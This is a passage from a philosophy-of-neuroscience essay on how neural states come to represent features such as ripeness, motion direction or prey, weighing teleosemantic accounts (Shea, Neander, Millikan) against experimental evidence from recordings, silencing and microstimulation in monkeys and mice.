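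The theory also handles flexible behaviour better than Dretske's does. The registers r and t aren't tied to any one movement, and together they can send the machine left or right, quickly or slowly. The correlation doesn't have to exist before learning starts, because it can develop along with the behaviour, as it does in training an artificial neural network. Shea also gives natural selection the explanatory role that Dretske reserved for learning. Dretske held that what an evolved state indicates does not explain the movements it produces in an individual. Shea thinks this is a mistake, because the correlation can help to explain how the behaviour was stabilised in the animal's ancestors.

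Shea's view of duplicates is less drastic than Dretske's may seem. He imagines two monkeys that lightning has just created. One grasps any grape it sees, and the other always grasps 15 degrees to the right of the grape. Shea says that at first neither monkey has representations, and neither gets it right or wrong in any substantial sense. But the first monkey soon eats some grapes, which reinforces its way of reaching and helps to keep it alive. It then has a task function, and the states that guide its hand start to have content. Under theories that rely only on evolutionary history, its states would never have content.

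Functions could instead be based on outcomes that *would* help the animal, which would give the first monkey representations from the start. Shea objects that almost any outcome would help in some circumstances, and that a benefit that hasn't yet occurred can't help to cause the behaviour. These objections support basing functions on history, but they don't clearly show that a correspondence can't explain the monkey's first successful reach. The causal-explanatory criterion doesn't involve functions, so someone could accept it and say that the monkey represents the grape immediately.

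Rupert (2021), in a reply also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects to giving success such a central role. Cognitive scientists want to explain patterns in what people do, and many of these patterns are neither successes nor failures. A person asked to name furniture may be more likely to write "lamp" after seeing the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it. Someone frustrated with a broken can opener may throw it across the room. Explanations of such behaviour may well cite representations, yet it is odd to ask whether the behaviour succeeded. Shea could say that these representations got their content from other tasks, but Rupert doubts that the brain processes them similarly enough in both settings for this to work. The objection counts against tying all content to task functions, but it doesn't settle whether correspondences help to explain behaviour. Rupert thinks that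 much of Shea's framework could survive without its emphasis on success.

### Structural correspondence and place cells

Some behaviour seems to depend on a match between the structure of neural activity and the structure of what it represents, rather than on separate correlations. The best-known example is the place cells of the rat's hippocampus, where cells for nearby places tend to activate each other. The match is in the cells' activity and not in their physical layout. Artiga notes in *Understanding Structural Representations* that neighbouring cells are no more likely than others to stand for neighbouring places.

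Let f be the function that assigns each cell to its place. Let V be the relation that holds between two cells when they tend to activate each other, and H the relation that holds between two places when they are close together. There is a structural correspondence if, for any two cells v₁ and v₂:

V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

Before a run, a rat's place cells fire in sequences. Following Shea, Artiga supposes that rats use these sequences to choose short routes, by picking the shortest one that leads to the goal. Say that one route to some food activates four cells in turn and another activates seven. A rat that picks the four-cell sequence will take the shorter route, provided that the relations among the cells match the relations among the places.

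If an experimenter rewired the cells so that those for distant places activated each other, while every cell still fired in its usual place, a decoder could work out the rat's location as accurately as before. But the rat would choose bad routes, perhaps including some through walls. The correspondence that explains the rat's choice of routes is therefore between the cells' connections and the layout of places, whereas the one that makes location decodable is between the cells' firing and the rat's location.

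A structural correspondence can also exist without being exploited. Neighbouring cells in V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, but one hypothesis is that this layout merely saves energy by keeping strongly connected cells close together. If so, rearranging the cells without changing their connections or what they respond to would not affect what the animal could see.

Some philosophers think that a state is a special kind of representation when a system exploits its structure. In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) defend a version of this view with four conditions. The state must correspond in structure to something relevant to the task, and it must guide action through that correspondence. The system must also be able to use the state "offline", as when a rat plans a route it is not currently running, and to detect errors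 in it. Lee and Calder don't claim that all representations meet these conditions. Artiga reports that Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski likewise distinguish structural representations from mere detectors, and that they argue that structural correspondence is causally relevant to successful behaviour.

Artiga accepts that a correspondence can causally explain behaviour but doubts that this marks out a distinctive kind of representation. Some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose that one of these cells fires 50 times faster when ultrasound is present. The cell's two firing rates are related to each other, and so are the presence and absence of ultrasound, so on a loose definition even this detector exploits a structural correspondence. A stricter definition could require that the animal use the relation between the firing rates itself. The cricket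 would not meet this requirement, because it would escape just as well if the cell fired 100 times faster, as long as it did so when ultrasound was present.

But simple associative learning would pass this test. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, and the local bees learn to associate pink with nectar. Other bees, living near a sunflower field, learn to associate yellow with nectar. When the paint disappears, the first bees do worse because their learned link between pink and nectar no longer matches a link in the world. The bees rely on a relation between internal states, but few people would say they have a map.

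A stricter definition could demand offline use, a component that responds to relations between states, or a variety of operations on those states. Place cells plausibly meet all of these demands. Artiga worries that these added features, rather than the structural correspondence, may be what makes place cells such convincing representations. A system can also have one of these features without the others. For instance, a body clock can keep time for days without outside input, so even a detector can work offline.

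Artiga seems right that "exploits a structure" covers too many things to pick out a single kind. This matters little for the causal-explanatory criterion, because both sides agree that a match in structure can help to explain why an animal succeeds.

### Prism glasses

Prism glasses show most directly how a correspondence can matter while the neural state and its effects stay the same. Instead of glasses that flip the image, consider a pair that shifts everything 15 degrees to the right. In a simple model, a person's visual state v equals the angle of a target, x, and their hand goes to the angle v. Without the glasses, v = x and the hand arrives at the target. With them,

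v = x + 15

A target straight ahead now produces the state that a target 15 degrees to the right used to produce. That state still sends the hand 15 degrees to the right, so the hand misses. Only the target position that goes with the state has changed, and that change explains the miss. By contrast, changing the meaning of the soprano's words would make no difference to the glass.

The person then adapts. Suppose the hand goes to v − c, where the correction c starts at zero and grows after each reach by a fifth of the remaining error. The miss shrinks from 15 degrees to about 5 after five reaches and to under 2 after ten. If the person then takes the glasses off, v equals x again but the correction remains, so the hand lands about 13 degrees to the left. The mismatch between state and target has changed how the arm responds to the state. The correspondence therefore explains the initial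 miss and, through learning, helps to explain the later change in movement.

The correspondence explains whether the movement made on a given reach hits the target, not the movement itself, so the description of the behaviour matters. If the behaviour is "the arm moved 15 degrees to the right", the neural state and the body are enough to explain it. If it is "she missed the cup", the explanation has to include where the cup was and how the visual state was related to it. The causal-explanatory criterion is about behaviour *concerning a feature*, so descriptions of the second sort are the relevant ones.

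Shea mentions prism glasses only in passing, but his theory suggests an account of when the error ends. At first, v = 15 represents a target 15 degrees to the right, because that correlation explains how the person's reaching was stabilised. If the target is straight ahead, v = 15 misrepresents its position. As feedback stabilises the new way of reaching, the correlation between v = 15 and a target straight ahead starts to explain success, and v = 15 comes to represent a target there. This change probably does not happen at one exact reach. Decoding would not reveal it, because v carries the same information about targets throughout.

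### Egan's objection and a reply

Egan accepts that neuroscientists can explain what the brain does, but denies that content is part of the explanation. As Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs her argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, the theory itself specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes and the processes that compute it. For example, an early stage of vision may compute a function that sharpens gradual changes in brightness. The theory also includes facts about which external conditions the internal states reliably correlate with in normal surroundings. Egan says that these together are enough to explain why the system succeeds and sometimes fails. Saying that a state represents an edge or a face is a "gloss", which helps readers see how the theory bears on what they wanted to understand.

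She gives two reasons. Scientists identify a mechanism by the function it computes, which can stay the same while the content changes. Also, no natural relation determines which of the many conditions that a state accompanies is its content, so scientists choose the one that suits their purposes.

Heemskerk replies by citing Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of macaque brain cells that respond to faces. The researchers marked landmarks on photographs of 200 faces and reduced each face to 50 numbers. Half of the numbers described the face's shape, such as its width and the height of the eyes, and the rest described its appearance apart from shape, such as skin texture. Each cell's response depended on a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights particular to that cell. A linear decoder computes the same kind of sum.

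Cells in the middle face patches mostly weighted shape, and cells in a patch further forward mostly weighted appearance. Both kinds compute a dot product, so Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao must be distinguishing them by content. One could object that different weights make the mathematical functions different, but Heemskerk answers that the choice of weights would then look arbitrary, because only the cells' responses to features of real faces determine what the weights should be. Without those features, the mathematics would not explain how the animal recognizes anyone.

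Heemskerk answers Egan's second reason by limiting a state's content to what the system can both detect and decode, a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 spikes a second for green and 100 for blue, but the neurons that receive its signals respond to any rate above 50 as they do to 50. An experimenter could tell the colours apart by recording from this neuron, but the rest of the brain couldn't, so the difference between green and blue wouldn't be part of the neuron's content.

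The face cells show that an explanation of face recognition has to mention features of faces. But Egan's theory already includes the conditions that internal states correspond to. She could likewise say that with prism glasses, the visual system computes what it always did, but the relation between its states and the targets has shifted, so the hand misses. This explanation cites a correspondence without calling it content. Her objection therefore leaves the third claim about neural states largely intact. Heemskerk adds an explanation of why some correspondences matter more than others. For example, faces occur together with hands, but that correspondence doesn't help a monkey recognize anyone.

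Heemskerk's limit is only as reliable as the evidence about what the brain can decode. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the activity of about 200 cells using a linear method, and concluded that the brain probably uses a similar one. Heemskerk acknowledges that this conclusion needs further testing.

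## Which of several correlated features is represented

A neural state that corresponds to one feature also corresponds, to some degree, to everything correlated with that feature. Activating or silencing the state changes the information available about all of these features at once, so this kind of experiment can show that the state helps to cause behaviour without showing which feature it represents.

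### Red apples and ripe apples

In some varieties of apple, the red ones tend to be ripe. Pohl and colleagues point out that an experimenter who used such a variety, and ignored colour, could mistake a neural response to redness for a representation of ripeness. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose an animal sees 100 apples:

| | Ripe | Unripe |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 45 | 5 |
| Green | 5 | 45 |

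One of the animal's neural states is active whenever the apple is red and inactive whenever it is green. A decoder that outputs "ripe" when the state is active classifies 90 of the 100 apples correctly. Half of the apples are ripe, so the uncertainty about ripeness is 1 bit, and knowing the state reduces it by 0.53 bits.

Yet the state contains no information about ripeness beyond what colour provides. It is active for every red apple, so it can't help to tell the 45 ripe ones from the 5 unripe ones. Pohl and colleagues measure this with conditional sensitivity. Write s for ripeness, r for the neural state and n for colour:

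conditional sensitivity = I(s;r|n) / H(s|n)

The denominator is the uncertainty about ripeness that remains once colour is known. Whichever colour an apple is, the odds are 9 to 1, which leaves 0.47 bits. The numerator is the part of this uncertainty that the state removes, which is zero, so the conditional sensitivity is 0/0.47 = 0.

A second measure, invariance, concerns whether the state still varies with colour among apples that are equally ripe:

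invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Among the 50 ripe apples, the state is active for the 45 red ones and inactive for the 5 green ones, so its remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits. Among the unripe apples, 5 are red and 45 are green, so the uncertainty is the same. Colour accounts for all of this variation, so the invariance is 1 − 0.47/0.47 = 0.

Suppose the animal has another state that responds to smell and matches ripeness for 90% of apples of each colour. Ripeness can be decoded equally well from both states, but the new measures distinguish them.

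| | State that responds to colour | State that responds to smell |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in decoding ripeness | 90% | 90% |
| Information about ripeness | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Conditional sensitivity to ripeness, given colour | 0 | 0.45 |
| Invariance to colour | 0 | 1 |

These measures work only if the experimenter thinks of colour as an alternative and can find some apples that are red but unripe, or green but ripe. If every red apple were ripe and every green one unripe, knowing an apple's colour would remove all uncertainty about its ripeness. Conditional sensitivity would then be 0/0, and the data could not distinguish a representation of ripeness from one of colour.

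Pohl and colleagues would say that the first state represents colour. But suppose the animal eats an apple whenever this state is active. It eats all 50 red apples, 5 of which are unripe. Activating the state while the animal was looking at a green apple would make it eat that one too, so the state is used in behaviour. If the state means "red", it represented the 5 unripe apples correctly, and the animal ate badly because red apples aren't always ripe. If it means "ripe", it misrepresented them. Someone who prefers "ripe" can accept every number in the table and agree that the state tracks ripeness only through colour.

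### Causes of the state and conditions for success

Most philosophers who have tried to settle such cases appeal to biological functions. Ruth Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, uses "teleosemantics" for accounts on which functions determine what inner representations mean. She and Karen Neander both hold such accounts but disagree about which functions matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out both views.

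On Neander's account of perception, a perceptual state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to, and a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. If the animal's visual system evolved partly because redness caused it to enter this state, the state represents redness. It can't represent ripeness, because two apples of the same colour affect the eye in the same way whether or not they are ripe. The visual system was therefore never sensitive to ripeness, so natural selection can't have favoured it for that sensitivity.

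Neander argues that the visual state caused by a red apple represents the apple rather than the light it reflects, even though the apple affects the visual system only through that light. Her reason is that the system evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the apple, and not the other way round.

Millikan puts more weight on the consumer, the system that acts on the representation. The consumer can be another animal. In an example from *Teleosemantics*, some monkeys run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. Each call is true when the listeners' response would help them survive. In the apple-eater, the consumer is whatever makes the animal eat when the state is active. If this system evolved because it nourished the animal's ancestors, and it did so when the apples were ripe, the state means "ripe".

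Shea's criterion gives the same result, as long as getting ripe fruit is the task function. The state's correlation with ripeness directly explains how the animal gets ripe fruit, whereas its correlation with redness explains this only if we add that red apples are usually ripe. The state can represent ripeness without being caused by it. Shea imagines a cell that responds to patches of light on the ground where prey tend to land a moment later. On his view, the cell could represent the location of prey that hasn't arrived yet.

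Millikan's view can lead to odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski about creatures called kimu. A mutation causes some of them to enjoy an inner state produced by red things, so every morning they climb a hill to see the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's view, the state means that there are no snorf around. But a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and might not recognise a snorf if it saw one. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red, as Neander's account implies.

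Millikan accepts the surprising conclusion. Shea does too, if the kimu are simple enough, and adds that our intuitions probably come from imagining that the kimu consciously see red. Intuitions about invented animals are weak evidence, but the example shows a drawback of accepting the conclusion. If the state means "no snorf here", its content doesn't help to predict that the kimu will walk up to the flag.

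### The frog

Philosophers have argued about these questions mainly using the example of the frog, which shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet moving on the end of a wire. In Shea's simplified version, each of many cells in the frog's retina triggers a strike at a different location. The firing of one such cell, R, correlates with the presence of a fly at the location where it triggers a strike, and also with the presence there of food and of something small and dark.

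Neander's and Millikan's accounts give R different contents. Nicholas Agar proposes another content, which combines the visible features with the nutritional ones. Manolo Martínez thinks R represents the natural kind that explains why these features occur together.

| Account | What R represents at its location | Is R mistaken about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
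| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Shea | A fly, or a flying nutritious object | Yes |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes |
| Martínez | Something like a fly | Yes |

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that evolutionary history can't determine which of several correlated features a neural state represents. Suppose that in some pond all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have been equally good for a frog's ancestors, and we could describe the function of the snapping mechanism either way.

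The usual reply is that natural selection is a causal process, so two features can always occur together without both explaining why a trait survived. The darkness of a frog's prey, for example, doesn't nourish the frog. Artiga (2011) notes in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that this reply has come under serious attack. One difficulty is that darkness also helped cause the mechanism to survive. Small dark things activated it, which led the frog to catch them, and eating them kept the frog alive. Visible features matter at the start of this sequence and nutrition at the end, so the causal history alone doesn't determine which of them R represents.

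Neander chooses the start because the resulting contents fit the science of vision. Mainstream theories of vision hold that the brain represents an object's surface features before it represents deeper properties, such as whether the object is edible. If R meant "food", the frog would skip the first stage. Shea replies that finding out how an animal detects its prey is a different project from explaining its behaviour. A toad that moves to a place full of small, dark, inedible things will do badly, and Shea thinks "small, dark and moving" explains this poorly. But saying that the toad correctly detects small dark things, which aren't food in this place, seems to explain the failure just as well.

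The two sides disagree less about more complicated brains. Shea agrees that human vision represents size, shape and speed as steps towards recognising a fly, because separate stages of processing do separate jobs and many kinds of behaviour use each stage. Similarly, if the apple-eater also used its colour state to find its red-feathered mate, it would be harder to argue that the state means "ripe".

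Accounts based on success also have trouble explaining why R means nothing more specific than "food". A fly carrying a disease would not have helped the frog, nor would a healthy fly with a hungry crow beside it. Neander objected that, on Millikan's view, R should therefore mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that R could mean this only if the signals reaching the frog's eye carried information about infection and crows, and they don't. The answer is reasonable, but it lets a state's causes help fix its content, which makes Millikan's account more like its rival. Shea answers instead that causal explanations don't normally list everything that could have gone wrong.

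### Disjunctions and mistakes

If a state's content were whatever it correlates with best, it could hardly ever be mistaken. When the apple-eater's state is active, the probability that the apple is ripe is 0.9, but the probability that it is ripe *or* red is 1. For any conditions C₁ and C₂,

P(C₁ or C₂ | r) ≥ P(C₁ | r)

so adding alternatives can never weaken the correlation. If something else activates the state, such as a green apple under a red lamp, we can add that to the list as well. This is the disjunction problem, which also arose for the electrical socket that looks like a face.

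Neander and Millikan both avoid this problem, but they count different things as mistakes. Suppose a ripe green apple looks red because of the lamp. On Neander's account, the visual state misrepresents the apple, since the visual system evolved to enter this state in response to red things. On Millikan's, the state is correct because the apple is ripe, though only by luck. If the apple is instead red but unripe and seen in daylight, the state is correct for Neander and mistaken for Millikan. Critics have worried that Neander leaves too little room for error, because her frog isn't wrong about the pellet. But frogs can still make mistakes on her account. Those with damage to the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs, which are not small, dark, moving things.

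Shea rules out most disjunctions because they make poor causal explanations. Suppose a frog's ancestors ate only three species of fly. Each species fed the frogs for the same reason, so "fly" explains the frogs' survival better than "species 1, species 2 or species 3" does. Shea would therefore rule out the list as the meaning of R.

Dretske suggested that learning could also help settle which feature is represented. He considered bacteria that steer by tiny internal magnets and need to avoid oxygen. In their normal surroundings, following the earth's magnetic field takes them down into mud that contains little oxygen, but a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. Their internal magnets have then misrepresented where the safe mud is, unless their function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske did not think this case could be decided, but an animal that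 can keep learning new signs of the same thing is different. If the apple-eater could learn to activate the same state by smell, then by softness, and so on, no fixed list of signs would describe what the state represents, but "ripe" would.

Philosophers disagree about whether this works, and it would leave innate responses like the frog's unexplained. Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories based on an animal's history have a persistent tension between giving states definite contents and allowing for mistakes.

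### What finer experiments can settle

Experimenters can often tell which of several correlated features a state responds to by making the features vary independently. For example, a picture with more dots usually has more of its area covered by dots, so neurons that seem to respond to number might respond to area instead. Researchers who study number therefore design sets of pictures in which number, dot size and spacing vary as independently as possible.

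It may still be unclear which feature is represented. Pohl and colleagues describe good evidence that the brain uses activity in the parietal cortex to judge number. Inactivating number-sensitive neurons there stopped monkeys from responding to number. Some studies have found that parietal responses to number don't depend on other visual features, or on whether people see or hear the items. Others have found that the responses also depend on size. The area might therefore represent a mixture of number and size, or its neurons might become tuned specifically to number only when a task requires it. More experiments could distinguish these hypotheses, which predict different neural responses.

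In the frog's case, by contrast, Baker and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether activity in the optic tectum means "frog food" or "small moving objects". More precise stimulation could show which patterns of activity have which effects, and so help establish the format of the representation, but it would not obviously settle the content. If an experimenter stimulated the right neurons and the frog snapped at an empty spot, the activity would be false on either reading, since neither food nor a small moving object was there. Offering the frog more pellets wouldn't help either, because Neander and Millikan agree about what it will snap at.

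Some experiments could still narrow the options for other animals. If a state responds to ripe apples whether the animal sees or smells them, but does not respond to unripe red ones, both approaches imply that it means "ripe". Experimenters can also control which feature brings success by choosing what to reward, so they know the relevant history of the animals they train. In Siegel and colleagues' motion task, the monkeys were rewarded for judging the direction of the dots, and many neurons in MT respond to direction. Both approaches would therefore give "direction" as the content of those neurons' activity, provided that the monkeys used that activity.

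Some ambiguity can remain even in laboratory experiments. Shea discusses a similar task, in which monkeys judged the colour or motion of dots. A state in the prefrontal cortex might mean that most of the dots are red, or that red is the predominant colour on the screen as a whole. Testing the monkeys on a few large red dots among many small green ones would show how they respond to a new kind of picture. But if both descriptions had fitted every rewarded choice in training, the test might not show which content the state had before. Shea thinks that the contents of simple systems really are indeterminate to this degree, and that systems with more interacting parts have more definite contents.

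The causal-explanatory criterion also allows more than one answer, depending on which behaviour is being explained. The state's correspondence with redness explains why the animal picks red apples over green ones. Its correspondence with ripeness also helps explain why the animal usually gets ripe fruit, or why it came to eat red apples at all. The criterion does exclude features that correlate with redness and ripeness but play no part in explaining the behaviour. Suppose all the red apples grew on the left-hand tree. An experimenter could then decode the tree from the state perfectly, but if the animal would have chosen and fed just as well with the trees swapped, the correspondence with the tree does not explain its behaviour.

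According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Bergman argues that the indeterminacy in the frog's case is acceptable because it resembles ordinary vagueness, and that it needn't extend to human beliefs. This seems right about the frog. Once we know what activates R, what R makes the frog do and why that kept its ancestors alive, the choice between "food" and "small, dark and moving" depends mostly on whether we want to explain how the frog sees or how it feeds.

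## How experiments test whether neural information is used

Many neurons in MT respond to the direction of moving dots, but this alone doesn't show whether a monkey relies on them to judge direction. Some experimenters look for signs of use in recordings, by testing whether neural activity predicts both the stimulus and the animal's behaviour. Others stimulate or silence neurons and measure how behaviour changes.

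### Recordings linked to behaviour

If people rely on the information in a brain region, the region should carry less of it when they make mistakes. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher tested this in 2007 by scanning people who were judging the category of objects. They could decode the category from early visual cortex and from the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds strongly to objects. But only the later region showed a stronger category pattern on correct trials than on incorrect ones. They concluded that people's judgements relied on the pattern in the later region, and that the pattern in early visual cortex was a by-product.

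Both conclusions need further assumptions. In the two-area model, activity in the inert area B matches the stimulus on 95% of correct trials but only 5% of incorrect ones, because B copies A's activity, including its errors. Visual signals reach the lateral occipital complex largely through early visual cortex, so early visual cortex must matter to the judgement even if people's errors arise later.

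People may also be more alert on the trials they get right, which could sharpen activity in many regions. An ambiguous stimulus avoids this problem because neither answer is wrong. In 1998, Bradley, Chang and Andersen showed monkeys moving dots that looked like the surface of a transparent, revolving cylinder. Nothing in the display indicated which side was in front, so the front and back appeared to swap from time to time. The monkeys reported what they saw, and the activity of many MT neurons changed with the report although the display stayed the same.

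The usual measure of such effects is choice probability, which *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (Britten, Newsome and colleagues, 1996) applied to MT. Among trials with the same stimulus, choice probability is the probability that the neuron fired more on a random trial where the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction than on a random trial where it chose the opposite direction. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing was unrelated to the choice. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) found an average of 0.54 in MT.

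Even a reliable choice probability has several possible explanations. The neuron's random fluctuations might push the monkey towards one answer, the forming decision might send signals back to the neuron, or something else, such as an expected reward, might affect both. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, found a way to separate some of these explanations by recording local field potentials before and after injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. Local field potentials are voltage fluctuations that partly reflect the inputs to a patch of cortex. Two monkeys judged motion during recordings from MT, and two judged shapes during recordings from V4.

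The drug stopped all spiking at the recording sites. Any remaining signal could reflect input to those sites, but could not affect behaviour through their output. Fluctuations at 30–70 Hz still predicted the monkeys' choices, with an average choice probability of 0.526 before the drug and 0.521 after it. At 70–150 Hz, the average choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501, no better than chance.

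So a sensory area can contain choice-related signals that do not contribute to the choice through that area. Hou and colleagues interpret the signals that disappeared as consistent with a causal role. Their disappearance is weaker evidence, because fluctuations at those frequencies closely follow local spiking and would have disappeared with it whether or not the spikes affected the choice. The drug also made the monkeys worse at both tasks, which is better evidence that MT and V4 contribute.

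Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues used reaction times instead of choices. A linear decoder that separates animals from inanimate objects draws a boundary between the activity patterns they evoke. If people categorize objects using something like this boundary, they should be slower to categorize objects whose patterns lie near it. In 2014, the group reported that distance from the boundary in human inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area, predicted reaction times. In a 2015 study using magnetic recordings from outside the head, they found that distances measured when the category was easiest to decode also predicted reaction times.

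This test is more demanding than decoding because the activity must predict differences among objects that people categorize correctly. But a copy of the activity that behaviour doesn't use would also pass if it preserved the distances.

A population of neurons might also carry information about both the stimulus and the choice without the stimulus information contributing to the choice. Suppose the number of spikes reveals the stimulus and their timing reveals the choice. A decoder could read both from the same neurons, even if the animal ignored the spike count. In 2017, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues proposed a measure called intersection information to detect such cases. In its simplest form, researchers check whether the animal is right more often on trials when they can decode the stimulus correctly from the activity in question. The spike count in this example would fail this test,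 although it would pass a decoding test. Activity that copies the signal driving the choice but has no effect on behaviour could still pass, and Panzeri and colleagues recommend combining the measure with interventions.

### Silencing and stimulating MT

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments that first recorded neural activity and then intervened on it. Monkeys judged which of two opposite directions a field of dots was moving in. Only some of the dots moved together, and the rest appeared at random positions. The experimenters measured a monkey's threshold, the percentage of dots that had to move together for the monkey to be right on 82% of trials.

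In one experiment, researchers injected a toxin that destroyed 2–3 square millimetres of MT on one side of a monkey's brain. The monkey's motion thresholds rose three- to eightfold in the opposite half of the visual field. Its thresholds in the other half did not change, and it needed no more contrast than before to judge the tilt of stationary stripes, so it hadn't just become tired or lost interest in the task. It recovered fully within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, recovered only partly, so pathways outside MT seem to have taken over some of its function.

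Newsome and colleagues point out that this result leaves MT's contribution unclear. MT might supply the direction signals itself, or it might only provide a steady drive that keeps another area working, with the direction signals coming from that area. Silencing MT can't distinguish these possibilities, but stimulating MT neurons with different preferred directions can.

| What the area does | Effect of silencing it | Effect of stimulating its "up" neurons | Effect of stimulating its "down" neurons |
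|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for this task | None | None | None |
| Supports the task in general | More errors | Some change | The same change |
| Supplies information about direction | More errors | More "up" answers | More "down" answers |

Salzman, Britten and Newsome carried out the stimulation experiment. This was possible because MT neurons that prefer the same direction sit together in columns, so a weak current affects mostly neurons with the same preference. They found a site with a consistent preferred direction, placed the dots where its neurons would respond to them, and stimulated the site on a random half of trials for as long as the dots were visible.

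The researchers stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys. Stimulation significantly changed the monkeys' answers at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it made them choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. If the effects had been unrelated to the neurons' preferences and independent across sites, the probability of at least 29 matches would have been about 3 in 100 million. The effects could be large. In one session, stimulation changed the monkey's answers as much as moving an extra 20.1% of the dots in the preferred direction would have.

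Other details make it unlikely that the current just pushed the eyes towards one of the answers. The position of the target that meant "preferred direction" varied widely between sites. The effect largely disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field to which the stimulated neurons responded. In one case, the preferred direction reversed abruptly along the electrode's path, and stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, later found that stimulating MT also sped up decisions in favour of the preferred direction and slowed those against it.

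This experiment comes closer than the lesions to testing the causal-explanatory criterion. If stimulating a single site produced more "up" answers, that would show only that its neurons affect the answer. But at 29 sites, the neurons' effects on the answers matched the direction of motion they normally respond to. The natural explanation for this match is that development and training connected neurons to the monkeys' answers according to the directions they signalled, much as Dretske's rat learned to press the lever when the light was on. The current also weakened the correspondence between activity and motion, because it could excite "up" neurons while the dots were moving down. The monkeys then made more mistakes, as one would expect if their success depended on that correspondence.

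### A strong signal in an area that seemed not to matter

Katz and colleagues tested whether a high choice probability identifies the neurons that matter most to a decision by comparing MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex. While a monkey watches moving dots, the firing of many LIP neurons gradually rises or falls, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger. LIP therefore appears to add up evidence for the decision. The average choice probability was 0.70 in LIP, compared with 0.54 in MT.

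The experimenters then silenced each area with muscimol while two monkeys judged motion. Silencing MT in six sessions reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Silencing LIP also did not bias the monkeys towards either answer.

A null result like this is convincing only if the drug worked. Electrodes next to the injection confirmed that neurons had stopped firing, over an estimated radius of about 2.5 millimetres. In another task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, the drug made them choose the one on the affected side 8.9% less often. In six further sessions, the experimenters put both answer targets on the affected side, which should have made it harder for LIP in the other hemisphere to compensate, and again saw no clear effect. A rough calculation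 from the reported statistics suggests that the true loss of sensitivity could have been as large as 9%, which is still much smaller than the loss after silencing MT.

Even so, LIP may contribute to such decisions. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues first mapped the part of LIP with the relevant neurons and found that it was large. They then silenced a volume about one and a half times as large as in the earlier study. All four monkeys became biased against answers on the side opposite the silenced LIP. In sessions with a clear bias, the monkeys were initially right on about 60% of trials where the correct answer was on that side, compared with 80–100% for the other side.

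The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone after 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. Other neurons had presumably taken over their role. Averaging across a whole session, or silencing too little of LIP, could easily have hidden the effect. Katz and colleagues had looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none, but with fewer of the relevant neurons silenced, the effect might have been too weak or too brief to detect.

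The two studies together suggest that LIP contributes, but don't show that it supplies evidence about motion. Jeurissen and colleagues found no consistent loss of sensitivity. The bias they found resembled the one that occurs when one answer becomes less probable or less valuable, and it could have arisen if LIP helped determine which places were worth looking at. They reply that silencing LIP in one hemisphere should mainly cause a bias even if LIP does supply such evidence, because LIP in the other hemisphere still carries evidence for both answers. They also note that stimulating LIP produces a small bias towards the stimulated neurons' target and changes response times accordingly. Katz and colleagues object that the stimulating current can spread to connected areas.

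Silencing an area can sometimes show more specifically what it does. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports the effects of silencing part of the superior colliculus, which helps control eye movements. Monkeys took longer to decide, especially when the motion was weak. The delay with the weakest motion was about five times as long as the delay in simply starting an eye movement. We would expect this pattern if the monkeys needed more evidence before committing to an answer, and silencing LIP did not produce it.

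### Comparing signals with effects across mouse cortex

By comparing many sites, experimenters can test which decodable signals predict the effects of silencing. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) did this across the upper surface of the cortex in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*. Mice saw striped patches on left and right screens and turned a wheel to bring the one with higher contrast to the centre. If there was no patch, they had to hold the wheel still.

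The experimenters imaged the cortex and recorded from individual neurons. Information about the patches appeared first in visual cortex and then in secondary motor cortex, a frontal area. Activity that distinguished trials with a movement from trials without one was much more widespread, and was strongest in primary motor and somatosensory cortex. Among trials with the same patches, signals that predicted the direction of the turn were rare before the movement began.

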